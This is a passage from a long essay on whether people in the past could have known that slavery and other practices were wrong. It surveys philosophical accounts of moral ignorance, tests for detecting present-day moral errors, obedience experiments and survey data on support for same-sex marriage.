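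Rosen's main example is a lord in ancient Sumer who buys and sells people captured in battle or unable to pay their debts. The lord has no false beliefs about slaves' abilities. He agrees that being a slave is terrible, as being ill is, but neither he nor anyone he knows has ever thought that owning slaves might be wrong. Rosen argues that the lord may be as thoughtful as anyone could reasonably expect, and that only a "moral genius" could have recognised that a practice everybody accepted was wrong. *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen, 2003) defends the general principle that moral ignorance can excuse just as factual ignorance can.

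A paper of 2004 turned this into a sceptical argument about blame in general. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructs it in ten steps, which reduce to these:

1. A person is to blame for a wrong act either directly or because he is to blame for something earlier that led to it.
2. He is directly to blame only if he knew, when he acted, that he had most reason not to do it.
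3. If he did not know this, he is to blame only if his ignorance was his own fault.
4. His ignorance was his own fault only if he knowingly neglected a duty to inform himself, for example by ignoring an objection that he knew he ought to consider.
5. All blame therefore depends on akrasia, which means knowingly acting against one's own better judgement, either in the act itself or at some earlier time.
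6. Nobody can be confident that akrasia took place, because someone who seems to have acted against his judgement may have briefly persuaded himself that he was right.
7. Nobody can therefore be confident that anyone is to blame.

The argument covers more than slaveholders. In notes from 1999, Rosen describes a woman who steals a taxi from a parent waiting in the rain with two children. She knows that it is wrong but does not think it matters much. Rosen counts this as ignorance too, because she is mistaken about how much other people's interests matter. On this view, almost all wrongdoing involves some moral ignorance.

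The Sumerian lord is the important case for whether past people could have known better. Rosen leaves open that the lord could have known slavery was wrong. He compares its wrongness to Fermat's Last Theorem, which any rational being could in principle have proved, although mathematicians took more than three centuries to do it. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, since the Germantown protest fits on a couple of pages and takes no special training to follow. But a short argument can still be hard to think of, and the Quakers had the advantage of learning the Golden Rule in childhood.

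Rosen's claim that nobody in the ancient Near East objected to slavery on principle is also hard to check, because slaves left almost no writing. One of the oldest surviving law codes, from the Sumerian city of Ur in about 2100 BC, sets a reward for returning runaways, so some slaves evidently did not accept their condition. The lord could have asked the slaves around him, but it is unknown whether they would have called their slavery unjust or merely bad luck.

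Rosen's other well-known example is weaker. Smith, an American father in 1952, saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters', and Rosen thinks he would have needed to invent a new sensibility to see that this was unfair. But about 30% of American college students at the time were women, and American women had been campaigning for equal education for a century, so Smith needed only to ask why other fathers were sending their daughters to college.

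### Replies to Rosen

FitzPatrick first rejects the claim that nobody can confidently identify akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. People often feel guilty while acting, and some later admit they knew better. He then rejects the more important claims that people are directly to blame only if they know they are acting wrongly, and that they are to blame for their ignorance only if they knowingly neglected their duty to inform themselves. He thinks people are to blame for their ignorance if we could reasonably have expected them to find out, given their abilities and opportunities, and they failed through a vice such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity.

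FitzPatrick's example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter sincerely thinks that his treatment of poor families is acceptable. But he knows how to test a belief, since he would never judge the stock market by listening to a single firm with an interest in the answer. He doesn't apply the same standard to his moral opinions, although he has lived for years in the same town as people who could have corrected them. FitzPatrick accepts that someone in Aristotle's circumstances may have found it much harder to recognise that slavery was wrong.

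Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, distinguishes uncertainty from sincere false belief. A woman who puts cyanide in a man's coffee may be blameless if she sincerely believes it is sugar, but she doesn't have that excuse if she thinks it is equally likely to be either. The diarist Lore Walb and Mayer's philologist both had doubts about Nazism, so neither could claim to have been confidently mistaken.

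Harman also denies that a confident moral mistake excuses anyone. She holds that we have a duty to believe the moral truths that bear on our actions, and that even careful thinkers can fail in it. She therefore rejects Rosen's claim that people are directly blameworthy only for acts they know are wrong. But she agrees with him, against FitzPatrick, that careful people often reach terrible conclusions. For example, a businessman may discuss his methods at length with a brother who disapproves of them and still decide that they are fine.

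Mason and Wilson (2017), in *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance*, reject the claim that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they knowingly did something wrong earlier. They argue that ignorance often comes from vices of arrogance, which protect people's high opinion of themselves, or vices of laziness, which protect their comfort. They think these vices can make ignorance blameworthy even when nearly everyone shares it.

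These replies do not all show that past people could have known better. In the earlier paper, Mason observes that some critics blame the slaveholder for missing what is obvious to us but was not obvious to him. Mason would rather blame him for his bad will, which could be fair even if Rosen is right about how little the Sumerian lord could have known. Harman says that ordinary people who know the facts of what they are doing often have sufficient evidence that it is wrong, but she does not defend this claim. FitzPatrick gives the best reason to think that someone could have known, but it applies only where people could have heard critics.

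### Moral perception and missing concepts

All these arguments concern beliefs, but people also have to notice that a situation raises a moral question. Iris Murdoch thought philosophers had neglected this. In a 1964 essay, later included in *The Sovereignty of Good*, she described a mother who considers her daughter-in-law common and childish but always treats her politely. The mother suspects that she may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. In time she finds the young woman refreshingly simple and youthful. The mother's behaviour has not changed, but she has corrected a moral mistake through what Murdoch, borrowing from Simone Weil, called "attention", a patient and loving effort to see another person as they are.

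Lawrence Blum applied the idea to injustice in the early 1990s. In one of his examples, a white man called Tim is waiting for a taxi near a Black woman and her daughter. A taxi drives past them and stops for him, and he gets in, feeling relieved. Tim may sincerely believe that racial discrimination is wrong, but he can't act on that belief until he notices that the driver may have just discriminated. If he realises this only on the way home, he has already lost the chance to offer them the taxi.

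The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example corrects herself alone, but Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency*, argues that people usually learn from their society what to notice, including which harms matter and whose interests count. He draws on experiments from the 1990s by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, in which a stranger bumped into male students and insulted them. Students from the American South, where men traditionally defended their honour with violence, reacted more angrily than Northerners and had larger rises in cortisol and testosterone, hormones linked to stress and aggression. The experiments are good evidence that upbringing affects what people experience as an offence, but they do not show that the Southerners were unable to see anything wrong with violence.

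A society may also lack a concept for a particular wrong. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker tells the story of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University until the mid-1970s. A distinguished professor repeatedly groped her and made sexual gestures in front of her. The stress made her physically ill, and she resigned when the university did not grant her a transfer. She applied for unemployment benefit but did not know how to describe what had happened, so she gave personal reasons, and the officials turned her down. When she and other women at Cornell met to discuss it, they found they all had similar stories. In 1975 they settled on the name "sexual harassment".

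Rudy-Hiller argues that, without this concept, both men and women lacked a way to recognise these acts as a serious wrong. He uses the case against Harman, because the facts were in plain view but people did not treat them as evidence, and against Moody-Adams, because no one can choose to ignore an idea that does not yet exist. His argument seems right about the benefits office, which had no category for Wood's complaint. It is less plausible about the professor, who did not need a new phrase to see that she was trying to get away from him. Wood herself knew that something was badly wrong, but she lacked a way to make other people take it seriously.

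Recent work on moral progress separates people who lack a concept from people who have it but fail to apply it. The historian Martin Gilbert recorded an example of the latter from the Second World War. Some villagers were talking of throwing Renée Lindenberg, a Jewish girl of four or five, down a well. A woman said, "She's not a dog after all", and they let the girl live. The villagers already knew what a human being was and how to treat one, and the remark made them apply this knowledge to the child.

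People may also fail to apply a new concept once they have it. In surveys of American federal employees between 1980 and 1994, about 40% of women reported sexual harassment, although the term was well known by then. When women began posting their experiences under the hashtag #MeToo in October 2017, about 4.7 million people joined the discussion on Facebook within a day. Most of these stories described something the public could already name but had not realised was so common.

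Most defenders of slavery and segregation already had the concepts they needed to recognise these wrongs, such as theft, cruelty and fairness. The Germantown protesters used only concepts like these. Friedrich Kellner recognised the murder of the Jews as a crime in 1941, before anyone had published the word "genocide". Missing concepts probably matter more for wrongs that occur as scattered incidents in ordinary life, where each incident looks like one person's bad luck.

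### What these views predict about the present

Some of these philosophers give meat-eating or factory farming as an example of a possible present-day wrong. If factory farming is a grave wrong, they would give different reasons why people don't recognise it.

If Moody-Adams is right, most shoppers could learn in an evening how farms treat animals, but they avoid doing so. On Benson's view, the farms themselves are a large part of the problem, because few customers ever see inside one. Both would expect information to change many minds, as it did when British campaigners published the plan of the slave ship *Brookes*. Rudy-Hiller expects less from information, because he thinks a person can know every fact about factory farming and still see the animals only as food until critics offer another way of looking at them.

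Arpaly describes a vegan called Vera who suspects that most of her friends know they should stop eating meat but like it too much to stop. If Vera is right, better moral perception would do little to change their behaviour.

Bennett would advise looking for practices that people can accept only when they don't have to watch them. This could catch some real wrongs, but it would also flag acceptable practices such as surgery, which is unpleasant to watch. Mason and Wilson's account suggests examining beliefs that protect our comfort or our good opinion of ourselves. Fricker's example suggests listening to people who are distressed by something they cannot easily explain, especially when several of them describe the same thing. Animals cannot compare experiences in this way, so a wrong done to them would need human witnesses.

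FitzPatrick's view gives reason to be fairly hopeful about open societies, where most wrongs already have critics and anyone can take those critics as seriously as they would take a warning about their own investments. Harman would warn that a person can take the critics this seriously and still get the answer wrong.

Rosen's view is the bleakest about wrongs that nobody has yet criticised. Factory farming is no longer one of these, because people have argued against it for decades. But if he is right about the Sumerian lord, honest and thoughtful people today may never question some other wrongs, because no one has yet given them a reason to.

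## Arguments and tests since 2004 for finding present errors

In 2004 Paul Graham described several ways to search for forbidden opinions that might be true. In 2010 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah listed three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. Evan Williams argued in 2015 that present-day societies are probably committing some enormous wrong, but did not try to identify it.

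### Graham's search for forbidden opinions

Graham begins with what he calls the conformist test, which asks readers whether they have any opinions they would be reluctant to express in front of a group of their peers. He thinks someone who has none is far more likely to believe whatever they are told than to have thought through every question alone and reached the acceptable answer each time. Mapmakers sometimes put small deliberate mistakes in their maps to catch people who copy them. Accepted opinion in every period also contains mistakes, so a person who shares all of them has probably copied too, and would probably have adopted the accepted opinions in Germany in the 1930s.

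The test may identify conformists, but people can pass it without having good judgement. A man who secretly wants to bring back slavery would pass, because he has an opinion he would hesitate to share. In *Avoiding Moral Fads?*, an online discussion of how a community could avoid mistakes like eugenics, one commenter proposed a stricter version. The commenter thought that people who cannot name several of their own opinions that most others find abhorrent or stupid would probably have been wrong about such questions in the past. The stricter version still doesn't distinguish sound unpopular opinions from vicious ones.

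The test also misjudges people whose peers are right. A Black resident of Birmingham in 1963 could have agreed with all her friends that segregation was wrong and said so freely among them. She might have failed the conformist test even though she was right about the main moral question in her city.

To find particular errors, Graham would start with opinions that get people into trouble. Nobody gets angry at a plainly absurd claim, such as that the people of Pittsburgh are ten feet tall, so anger suggests a worry that others might believe the claim. He also looks for labels that people use to dismiss an idea without calling it false. In 1917 the German general Erich Ludendorff used "defeatist" against those who wanted a negotiated peace, and Churchill's supporters used it in 1940.

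Another method is to compare societies. If people in many times and places have considered an idea harmless but our society forbids it, Graham thinks we may be mistaken. His example is a Harvard brochure from the early 1990s that told staff not to compliment colleagues on their clothes. He also suggests comparing the beliefs of a well-behaved teenager, who has learned all the current taboos, with those of an experienced person who has worked in several countries.

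Finally, Graham asks who creates taboos, and suspects that they usually come from groups powerful enough to enforce them but nervous enough to need them. Copernicus dedicated his book on the earth's motion to the pope and stayed out of trouble. Galileo got into trouble for repeating the idea when the Church was fighting the Reformation and was much more worried about unorthodox thinking.

All these methods look for forbidden opinions that may be true, not for accepted practices that are abhorrent, as slavery and eugenics were. The two searches overlap when a society punishes people for criticising such a practice, as Southern states did with abolitionists. But a search for punished opinions can miss critics whom people simply ignored, and it would probably have missed Gregory of Nyssa.

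Anger is also a poor guide to truth. Holocaust denial, which is a crime in Germany, makes people angry because it insults the victims and might win converts, not because they suspect it is true. Graham could reply that his methods only produce candidates, and that one must then check whether each is true. The evidence easily settles that for Holocaust denial, but there may be no comparable evidence on a disputed moral question, and his methods don't help to decide it.

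Graham would keep quiet about most forbidden opinions. To explain why, he imagines a movement to ban the colour yellow, whose opponents are labelled "yellowist". Anyone who defends yellow will spend his time arguing with anti-yellowists, which is a distraction unless yellow is the cause he cares about most. Graham recommends that people who want to fight back attack censorship in general, or use jokes and metaphors. Arthur Miller, for instance, wrote a play about the Salem witch trials while Congress was hunting communists.

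Keeping quiet is sensible for someone with other work to do, but if everyone with doubts keeps quiet, the likely result is the kind of pluralistic ignorance that helped preserve segregation.

### Appiah's three signs

Appiah published his proposal in *The Washington Post* in September 2010. Duncan Green quotes its three signs in *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010). The first is that people have already heard the arguments against a practice, usually for a long time. The second is that its defenders mostly appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity rather than moral arguments. The third is that its supporters practise what Appiah calls strategic ignorance, avoiding facts that would force them to face what they are part of. This is close to affected ignorance. Appiah's example is people who ate slave-grown sugar without thinking about how it reached them.

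The signs are plausible because each suggests that a practice would not survive close examination. People who had a good moral defence of a practice would probably use it, and they would not mind examining the practice if they expected to find nothing wrong. Appiah used the signs to pick four candidates for future condemnation: the prison system, industrial meat production, the institutional care of the elderly, and damage to the environment. Green thought the list was good and added several more candidates, including the coexistence of mass hunger and mass obesity.

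Industrial meat production fits the signs best. Philosophers have argued against it for decades, its customers often defend it by citing habit, taste or nutrition, and few of them want to see inside a slaughterhouse. Prisons fit less well, because their defenders do have moral arguments about just punishment and the safety of potential victims. These arguments may still fail to justify the number of prisoners. Williams estimates that at least one and a half million people incarcerated in the United States would be free if its incarceration rate were as low as in Britain, Canada or Mexico.

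An appeal to necessity can also be honest. A daughter who has a job and a father with advanced dementia may have no better choice than a care home, and she may dislike thinking about the home because it makes her sad. Planters also said they had no choice, and Appiah's signs do not distinguish her claim from theirs. To tell them apart, one has to investigate whether the practice really is necessary.

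The results also depend heavily on who applies the signs. Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin* complains that abortion "perfectly fits these criteria" but is missing from Appiah's list. Defenders of abortion do make moral arguments about a woman's right to control her body, so the fit is not perfect. But an opponent may regard those arguments as excuses, just as abolitionists regarded the planters' talk of mutual duty. To decide whether the defenders have a real moral argument, a person already needs a view on whether abortion is wrong, which is the question the signs were supposed to help answer.

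What later generations will condemn is also not the same as what is wrong. Smyth (2024) argues in *Backslide* that if certain social conditions helped people acquire moral knowledge, we should expect knowledge to be lost when those conditions disappear. A future majority might then condemn something harmless or bring back something terrible. The participants in *Avoiding Moral Fads?* easily imagined very different verdicts. One suggested that future critics might condemn today's anti-malaria programmes as colonialism, and another that they might condemn us for letting people die of malaria while we hesitated to release genetically engineered mosquitoes.

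### Williams's two arguments

Williams uses the term "moral catastrophe" for serious, large-scale wrongdoing shared by many members of a society. The harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult. As a rough measure of scale, he uses a million victims a year, about the rate at which the Nazis murdered Jews. He does not try to identify a current example.

Williams's inductive argument is that nearly every earlier society was guilty of a moral catastrophe without realising it. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and owned slaves. Williams thinks we too can see the progress we have made but not how much is still needed. He expects that the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right. He argues that our parents did not, since his own grew up when Americans took segregation for granted.

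Williams's disjunctive argument is that a society can go wrong in so many ways that it is unlikely to avoid all of them. He asks readers to imagine that every political cause they support has triumphed. They could still be wrong about whether fetuses or animals have rights, what damages children, how severely to punish criminals, or how much to give to the desperately poor. They might also have overlooked a victim nobody thinks about. In a footnote he raises the possibility that each human brain contains two minds, one of which spends its life obeying the other.

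Suppose someone is 95% confident that a particular practice is not catastrophically wrong, and equally confident about 14 others. If the 15 questions are independent, the chance that none of the practices is catastrophically wrong is 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46%. The chance that at least one is catastrophically wrong is therefore about 54%, even though the person is confident that each one, considered separately, is not.

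The answer depends on how the possible errors are related. In the table, the risk for each practice stays at 5% and only that relation changes.

| How the 15 possible errors are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| They all stand or fall together | 5% |
| They form five independent groups of three, and each group stands or falls together | 23% |
| All are independent | 54% |
| No two can be errors at once | 75% |

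Williams calls his figure conservative, partly because some errors exclude each other, such as punishing the same criminals too harshly and too leniently. Opposing pairs do raise the chance of at least one error, but only slightly. If 14 of the 15 possible errors formed seven such pairs, the chance would rise from 53.7% to 54.6%. It would reach 75% only if every error ruled out all the others.

Shared causes matter much more, and they lower the figure. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* describes past moral errors as widespread, correlated and biased, even on matters where people were very confident. A society that ignores the interests of people without power, for example, may mistreat women, slaves and foreigners for the same reason. The expected number of errors is 15 × 0.05, or 0.75, in every row of the table. Correlation raises the chance that a society has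 no catastrophic errors, but a society that has one probably has several.

The starting figures are also guesses, so Williams can show that small doubts add up to a large one, but not how large it should be. If each of 15 independent practices carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14%, and if each carries a 10% risk, it is 79%. People find it hard to judge small probabilities, and they tend not to lower their estimates enough when a possibility becomes more specific. If someone splits each of the 15 worries into four narrower ones but still gives each a 5% chance, the total rises from 54% to 95%, although nothing about the world has changed.

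### Is the present like the past?

The inductive argument assumes that our society resembles earlier ones. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) calls this assumption the weaker of the argument's two premises, but also calls it arrogant to suppose that we now understand morality completely. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims we do, but a more modest critic could argue that modern democracies have safeguards the Romans lacked, such as universal suffrage and a free press, so Rome is not a comparable society.

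Restricting the comparison to modern democracies is not very reassuring. Sweden had universal suffrage and a free press throughout its sterilisation programme, and North Carolina was still sterilising people in the 1970s. Modern democracies are also too few and too recent for anyone to estimate their rate of error reliably, and later generations may find wrongs in them that nobody has noticed yet.

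Another difficulty is that Williams counts past errors by present standards. People in almost any age could do the same and find nearly every other age guilty. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025, notes that many earlier societies would be aghast at our loss of honour, loyalty and respect for elders. A relativist would conclude only that values change, but for a realist this strengthens Williams's conclusion, because if ages disagree about fundamental questions, most of them must be wrong about something, and our confidence does not show that we are the exception.

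Anyone who thinks we are the exception needs to explain why. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* illustrates this with Suzy, who sees a stick in an aquarium and believes it is bent. If a thousand people agree with her and one does not, she can explain her belief by saying that human eyesight is generally reliable. If she then meets 10,000 people with normal eyesight who think the stick is straight, that explanation no longer works, because they have the same kind of eyesight, and she has to find a relevant difference between herself and them.

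Similarly, the ability to reason cannot by itself explain how we know slavery is wrong, since Aristotle could reason too and he defended it. Part of the difference may be that we have heard from people who were enslaved, and that their descendants can vote. If so, we have better reason to trust our views about the treatment of adult citizens than about the treatment of those who cannot vote or speak for themselves. The second group includes animals, future generations, people in distant countries and, in many places, prisoners. This suggests where to look for present errors, though it does not prove that we are wronging any of them.

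Williams admits that rejecting moral realism would defeat all his scenarios. Someone unsure about realism can include that doubt in the calculation. If the 54% is conditional on realism, and they give realism a 60% chance of being true, the result falls to about 32%, which is still high for something comparable to slavery.

### Faster inquiry and reversible policy

People sometimes respond to moral uncertainty by avoiding what might be wrong, as when someone who is unsure whether animals matter stops eating meat. Williams thinks a society cannot do this for every risk. Fighting a foreign war may be terribly wrong, but so may leaving people under a tyrant, and money spent on conservation cannot also be spent on feeding the hungry. He therefore looks for measures that would help whatever the catastrophe turns out to be.

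The first of these is faster intellectual progress. Williams imagines a philosopher who knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who can design a net that does not kill them. Dolphins benefit only once the three combine their knowledge and somebody persuades or compels the fishermen to use the net. Williams would pursue this progress as urgently as a war. He suggests considering more austere living, less privacy so that researchers can collect better data, and a medical system that concentrates on keeping people productive instead of easing the suffering of the old and dying.

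The medical proposal is uncomfortably close to the reasoning behind eugenics. Holmes also thought vulnerable people should make sacrifices for a public benefit that experts expected. Williams acknowledges that a later society might have to reverse extreme measures, but he thinks they may be worth the risk.

Williams's other proposal is to make society able to change course quickly. He recommends saving money, so that a country could afford to compensate victims or retrain half a million workers in the meat industry. He would avoid building towns where nobody can live without a car, in case we find a moral reason to give up cars. He also wants laws to expire unless legislators renew them. He cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861, as a warning. If the states had ratified it, it would have permanently prevented the federal government from abolishing slavery.

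Philosophical Disquisitions argues that these proposals are too vague and carry moral risks of their own. If people are biased towards certain errors, a freer market in ideas may spread those errors faster. A flexible society is also easier for a dangerous movement to remake, which is one reason to protect rights in a constitution. The essay suggests relying on a few principles that seem especially secure, such as that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

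History partly supports this objection. Thirty-two American states passed eugenic sterilisation laws between 1907 and 1937, and a more rigid legal system might have stopped some of them. Rapid change helps only when a society is moving in the right direction. Being able to undo a policy helps whichever way the society is moving, but repealing a law does not always undo its effects. Americans repealed Prohibition in under 14 years even though it was in the Constitution, but Carrie Buck could never have more children after she was sterilised. This is a reason to be most cautious about policies that do permanent harm to individuals.

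Expiry dates make mistaken laws easier to drop, but they also put good laws at risk. Congress made important parts of the Voting Rights Act temporary, so supporters had to win their renewal several times.

Forethought adopts Williams's term but uses it for any sufficiently large loss of value, whether or not many people are responsible for it. The essay lists what different moral outlooks would count as today's catastrophe. Opponents of abortion would point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, socialists to extreme inequality, and many religious people to the spread of unbelief. The list supports the disjunctive argument without invented probabilities, because if the present is deeply flawed on every plausible outlook, we can conclude that something is badly wrong without knowing which outlook is correct.

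But the conclusion is weaker than it looks. The list leaves out moderate views on which present societies are imperfect but decent, and a loss of value is easier to find than wrongdoing on the scale of slavery. Forethought also writes that past wrongs were often not obvious "even to the victims", which may be true of someone born into slavery in ancient Greece but is false of Samuel Sharpe in Jamaica or of Black Americans in the 1960s.

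The essay also considers wrongs that have not happened yet. If people create digital beings with moral status, owning them like software could be a grave injustice. But giving them full voting rights could let a fast-growing digital population control society. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* adds that fear of moral error can also do harm if it makes a society so meddling or paranoid that it stifles the freedom and openness it needs to improve.

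### Scoring the tests on past cases

The table applies Graham's and Appiah's tests to four practices to see whether the tests would have worked in the past. For Graham, it shows whether people got into trouble for criticising each practice, since his searches for punished opinions and for labels both depend on this.

| Practice | Graham: did critics get into trouble? | Appiah: were the arguments familiar? | Appiah: did defenders rely on custom or necessity? | Appiah: did supporters avoid looking? |
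|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in the American South, 1850s | Yes | Yes | Partly; clergymen also argued from scripture | Partly; buyers of cotton did, but planters saw slavery daily |
| Segregation in the United States, about 1960 | Yes in the South, seldom in the North | Yes | Mostly | Yes; most whites believed that schools were equal |
| Legal persecution of Jews in Germany, 1935 | Yes | Yes | No; Nazis called it a duty to the nation | Hardly; the government publicised the laws |
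| Eugenic sterilisation in the United States, 1927 | Seldom | Yes, though many were recent | No; supporters called it a duty to future children | Partly; judges did not check the claims about heredity |

Both tests do fairly well on slavery and segregation. Slavery should count for little in Appiah's favour, because he used it to illustrate his signs. The scores are also generous, since it is easy to recognise a bad excuse once everybody has rejected it. A churchgoing Southerner in 1855 might have said that the defenders of slavery had an excellent moral argument.

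In Nazi Germany, Graham's test would have produced a list that included the right answer, but the person using it would still have had to pick that answer out. A German who listed the opinions that got people into trouble in 1935 would have written down that Jews deserved equal rights. He would also have written down communism, in whose name Stalin's government had recently caused a famine that killed millions, along with the beliefs of Jehovah's Witnesses and many jokes about Hitler.

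Both tests do worst on eugenics. Chesterton and Boas could publish their criticisms without much danger, and eugenics was a new reform, so nobody defended it as an old custom. Appiah's signs are much better suited to inherited practices that people are too comfortable to give up than to errors presented as progress. The original post in *Avoiding Moral Fads?* gives two more examples of such errors: lobotomy, whose inventor won a Nobel Prize, and the "recovered memory" therapy of the 1980s and 1990s, which led to false accusations of child abuse. Its writer doubted that members of their own community would have fallen for the Nazis, but feared that many would have supported eugenics because scientists and doctors did.

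Even the writer's confidence about the Nazis may be misplaced. A commenter replied that before the Nazis succeeded in elections, they had strong support in German universities, where idealistic students were looking for a cause.

A fair test of Appiah's three signs must also count false alarms, meaning practices that show the signs but that later generations do not condemn. In 1910 drinking alcohol showed all three. Temperance campaigners had argued against it for about a century, drinkers mostly defended it by appealing to custom and pleasure, and respectable men who drank at home did not want to think about what went on in saloons or in drunkards' families. An American who used the signs to predict that the next generation would condemn drinking would have been right in 1920, when national Prohibition took effect, but wrong by 1933, when it was repealed.

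### Why a fairly accurate test can mislead

Suppose a society has 200 widely held moral views, and 10 of them are abhorrent. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of the abhorrent views and wrongly flags only 20% of the others. This test would probably be better than any that exists.

The test would flag 8 of the 10 abhorrent views and 38 of the 190 acceptable ones. Only 8 of those 46 flagged views, or about 17%, would be abhorrent, because there were so many more acceptable views to begin with. For at least half of the flagged views to be abhorrent, the test could wrongly flag no more than 8 of the 190 acceptable views, an error rate of about 4%.

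The test would still provide information. A view picked at random has a 5% chance of being abhorrent, compared with 17% for a flagged view and only about 1% for a view that passes. Someone with time to investigate 46 questions would do much better to choose the flagged ones than to pick at random. But a campaign to abolish everything the test flagged would attack 38 acceptable views along with the 8 abhorrent ones.

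Combining tests could improve the result. If a second test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 14 views would fail both, and 6 of those would be abhorrent. But the combination would miss 4 of the 10 abhorrent views, where a single test would miss 2. Real tests are also unlikely to be independent, because the same person usually applies them all. Someone who already dislikes a practice will tend to think that its supporters have weak arguments and are wilfully blind.

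These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many current views are abhorrent. If only 2 in 200 were, about 4% of the flagged views would be abhorrent, but if 50 in 200 were, the share would be about 57%. How seriously a person should take any warning therefore depends strongly on how many current views he thinks are abhorrent.

### Predicted and actual resistance

Many people believe they would have recognised and resisted the wrongs of the past. Psychologists cannot test this directly, but they have compared what people say they would do about wrongdoing with what people do when they encounter it.

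In a 2012 study, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange asked students in Amsterdam to help with an unethical experiment. A stern experimenter said he wanted to study the effects of cutting people off from all sights and sounds. He said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, and that some had asked to stop but were not allowed to. He then told each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting friends, without mentioning these effects, and left the room. The student could write the message, refuse, or report the experimenter to a research ethics committee using forms in the room.

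Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter. The researchers asked another 138 people what they would do in the same situation. Only 4% thought they would obey, and nearly two-thirds thought they would report him. The researchers found no significant personality differences among those who obeyed, refused and reported, so it would have been hard to pick out the resisters in advance.

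In 2009, Kerry Kawakami and colleagues found a similar gap in reactions to racism. They had non-Black participants in Toronto wait in a room with two actors, one Black and one white. As the Black actor left, he bumped the white actor's knee, and in some versions the white actor then made a racist remark about him. Other participants read about the incident or watched it on video and predicted how they would respond.

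The people who imagined the incident expected to be very upset by the racist remark, while those who were present showed little distress. Everyone then chose one of the two men as a partner for a task. About 17% of those who imagined the incident said they would choose the white man after he had made a racist remark, but about 63% of those who were present chose him.

Despite the gap, people do sometimes disobey. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to someone each time he failed a trial. Only 30% followed the orders, and the majority refused at some point as the comments got worse. These participants may have noticed the wrong more easily than the Amsterdam students, who only had to write a message, because they faced an identifiable victim and their task kept getting nastier.

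People also misjudge what leads someone to act. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey of 150 people from many professions, in which concern for others and loyalty were the main factors linked to whistle-blowing. Participants were consistently poor at predicting how important these would be, and expected features of the organisation to matter far more than they seemed to.

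These experiments are better evidence about courage than about moral judgement. The people who predicted they would report the experimenter evidently knew his request was wrong. Many of those who obeyed may have known it too, as many Germans did in 1938. But a wrong is also easier to see in a written description, which leaves out distractions and makes it almost obvious that there is a moral problem. The students in the room had to notice the problem for themselves while an authority was telling them what to do. The weak emotional reactions in Toronto suggest some people did not fully take in what they had just seen.

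A student who refused also risked only an awkward few minutes, while a German who hid a Jewish family from the Nazis risked prison or worse. Some people who go along with a small wrong might resist a great one, but it seems unwise to rely on this. Someone who feels sure he would have hidden the family is making the same kind of prediction as the 96% in Amsterdam who thought they would not obey.

In later experiments with 600 students, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo found that people were more likely to disobey when other rebels were nearby, or when someone had already opposed the injustice. The philologist whom Milton Mayer interviewed had waited for others to join him before he resisted. If many people are waiting like this, one person who objects early may make it easier for the rest to object.

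## Evidence on whether open discussion improves moral views

Early objectors can help only if their objections change other people's minds. The stronger claim that moral progress depends on open discussion has three parts that researchers can test separately: that discussion changes moral views, that it usually improves them, and that suppressing it prevents the improvement. Experiments support the first part, although most of the effects are small. The evidence for the other two is weaker, because people disagree about which views are better and nobody can rerun a country's history under different speech laws.

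### Same-sex marriage, 1996 to 2026

American opinion on same-sex marriage is probably the best-documented case of rapid moral change. According to Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans in March 1996 thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages. The share first passed 50% in 2011 and reached 71% in 2022 and 2023.

Gallup's early figures on support for same-sex marriage depend partly on how it asked the question. In May 2004, when the question followed others about gay rights, 42% were in favour. Without those questions, support was 33% in March and 32% in July. The wording also varied a little, but it seems that a few minutes of thinking about gay rights could change some people's answers.

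Support has since fallen to 65%. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the margin on the difference between two polls is nearly six, and the six-point fall only just exceeds it. But Gallup's figure has dropped every year since 2023, and other surveys also show a decline. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) interviewed more than 22,000 adults for *New survey finds strong majorities of Americans* (2026), which put support at 65% in 2025, down from 69% in 2022. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) found a larger fall in support for laws protecting gay and transgender people from discrimination in jobs, housing and public places, from 80% of Americans in 2022 to 68%. The figure was 71% in 2015.

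Republicans account for most of the decline in support for same-sex marriage. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 55% of them supported it in 2022 and 37% do now, while support among Democrats has stayed at 87%. Americans were free to discuss the subject throughout these years, so even if open discussion produced the earlier rise in support, it did not prevent the decline.

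### Rauch on free speech and gay rights

In *Kindly Inquisitors, Revisited* (2013), the American writer Jonathan Rauch argues that gay people owe their progress to free speech, including the free speech of people who hated them. He writes that when he was born in 1960, the US government refused to employ gay people, the police arrested them for having sex in their own homes, and psychiatrists called them sick. No law protected them from hostile speech, but Rauch thinks that any law against hateful speech at that time would have targeted gay people, in the name of protecting children.

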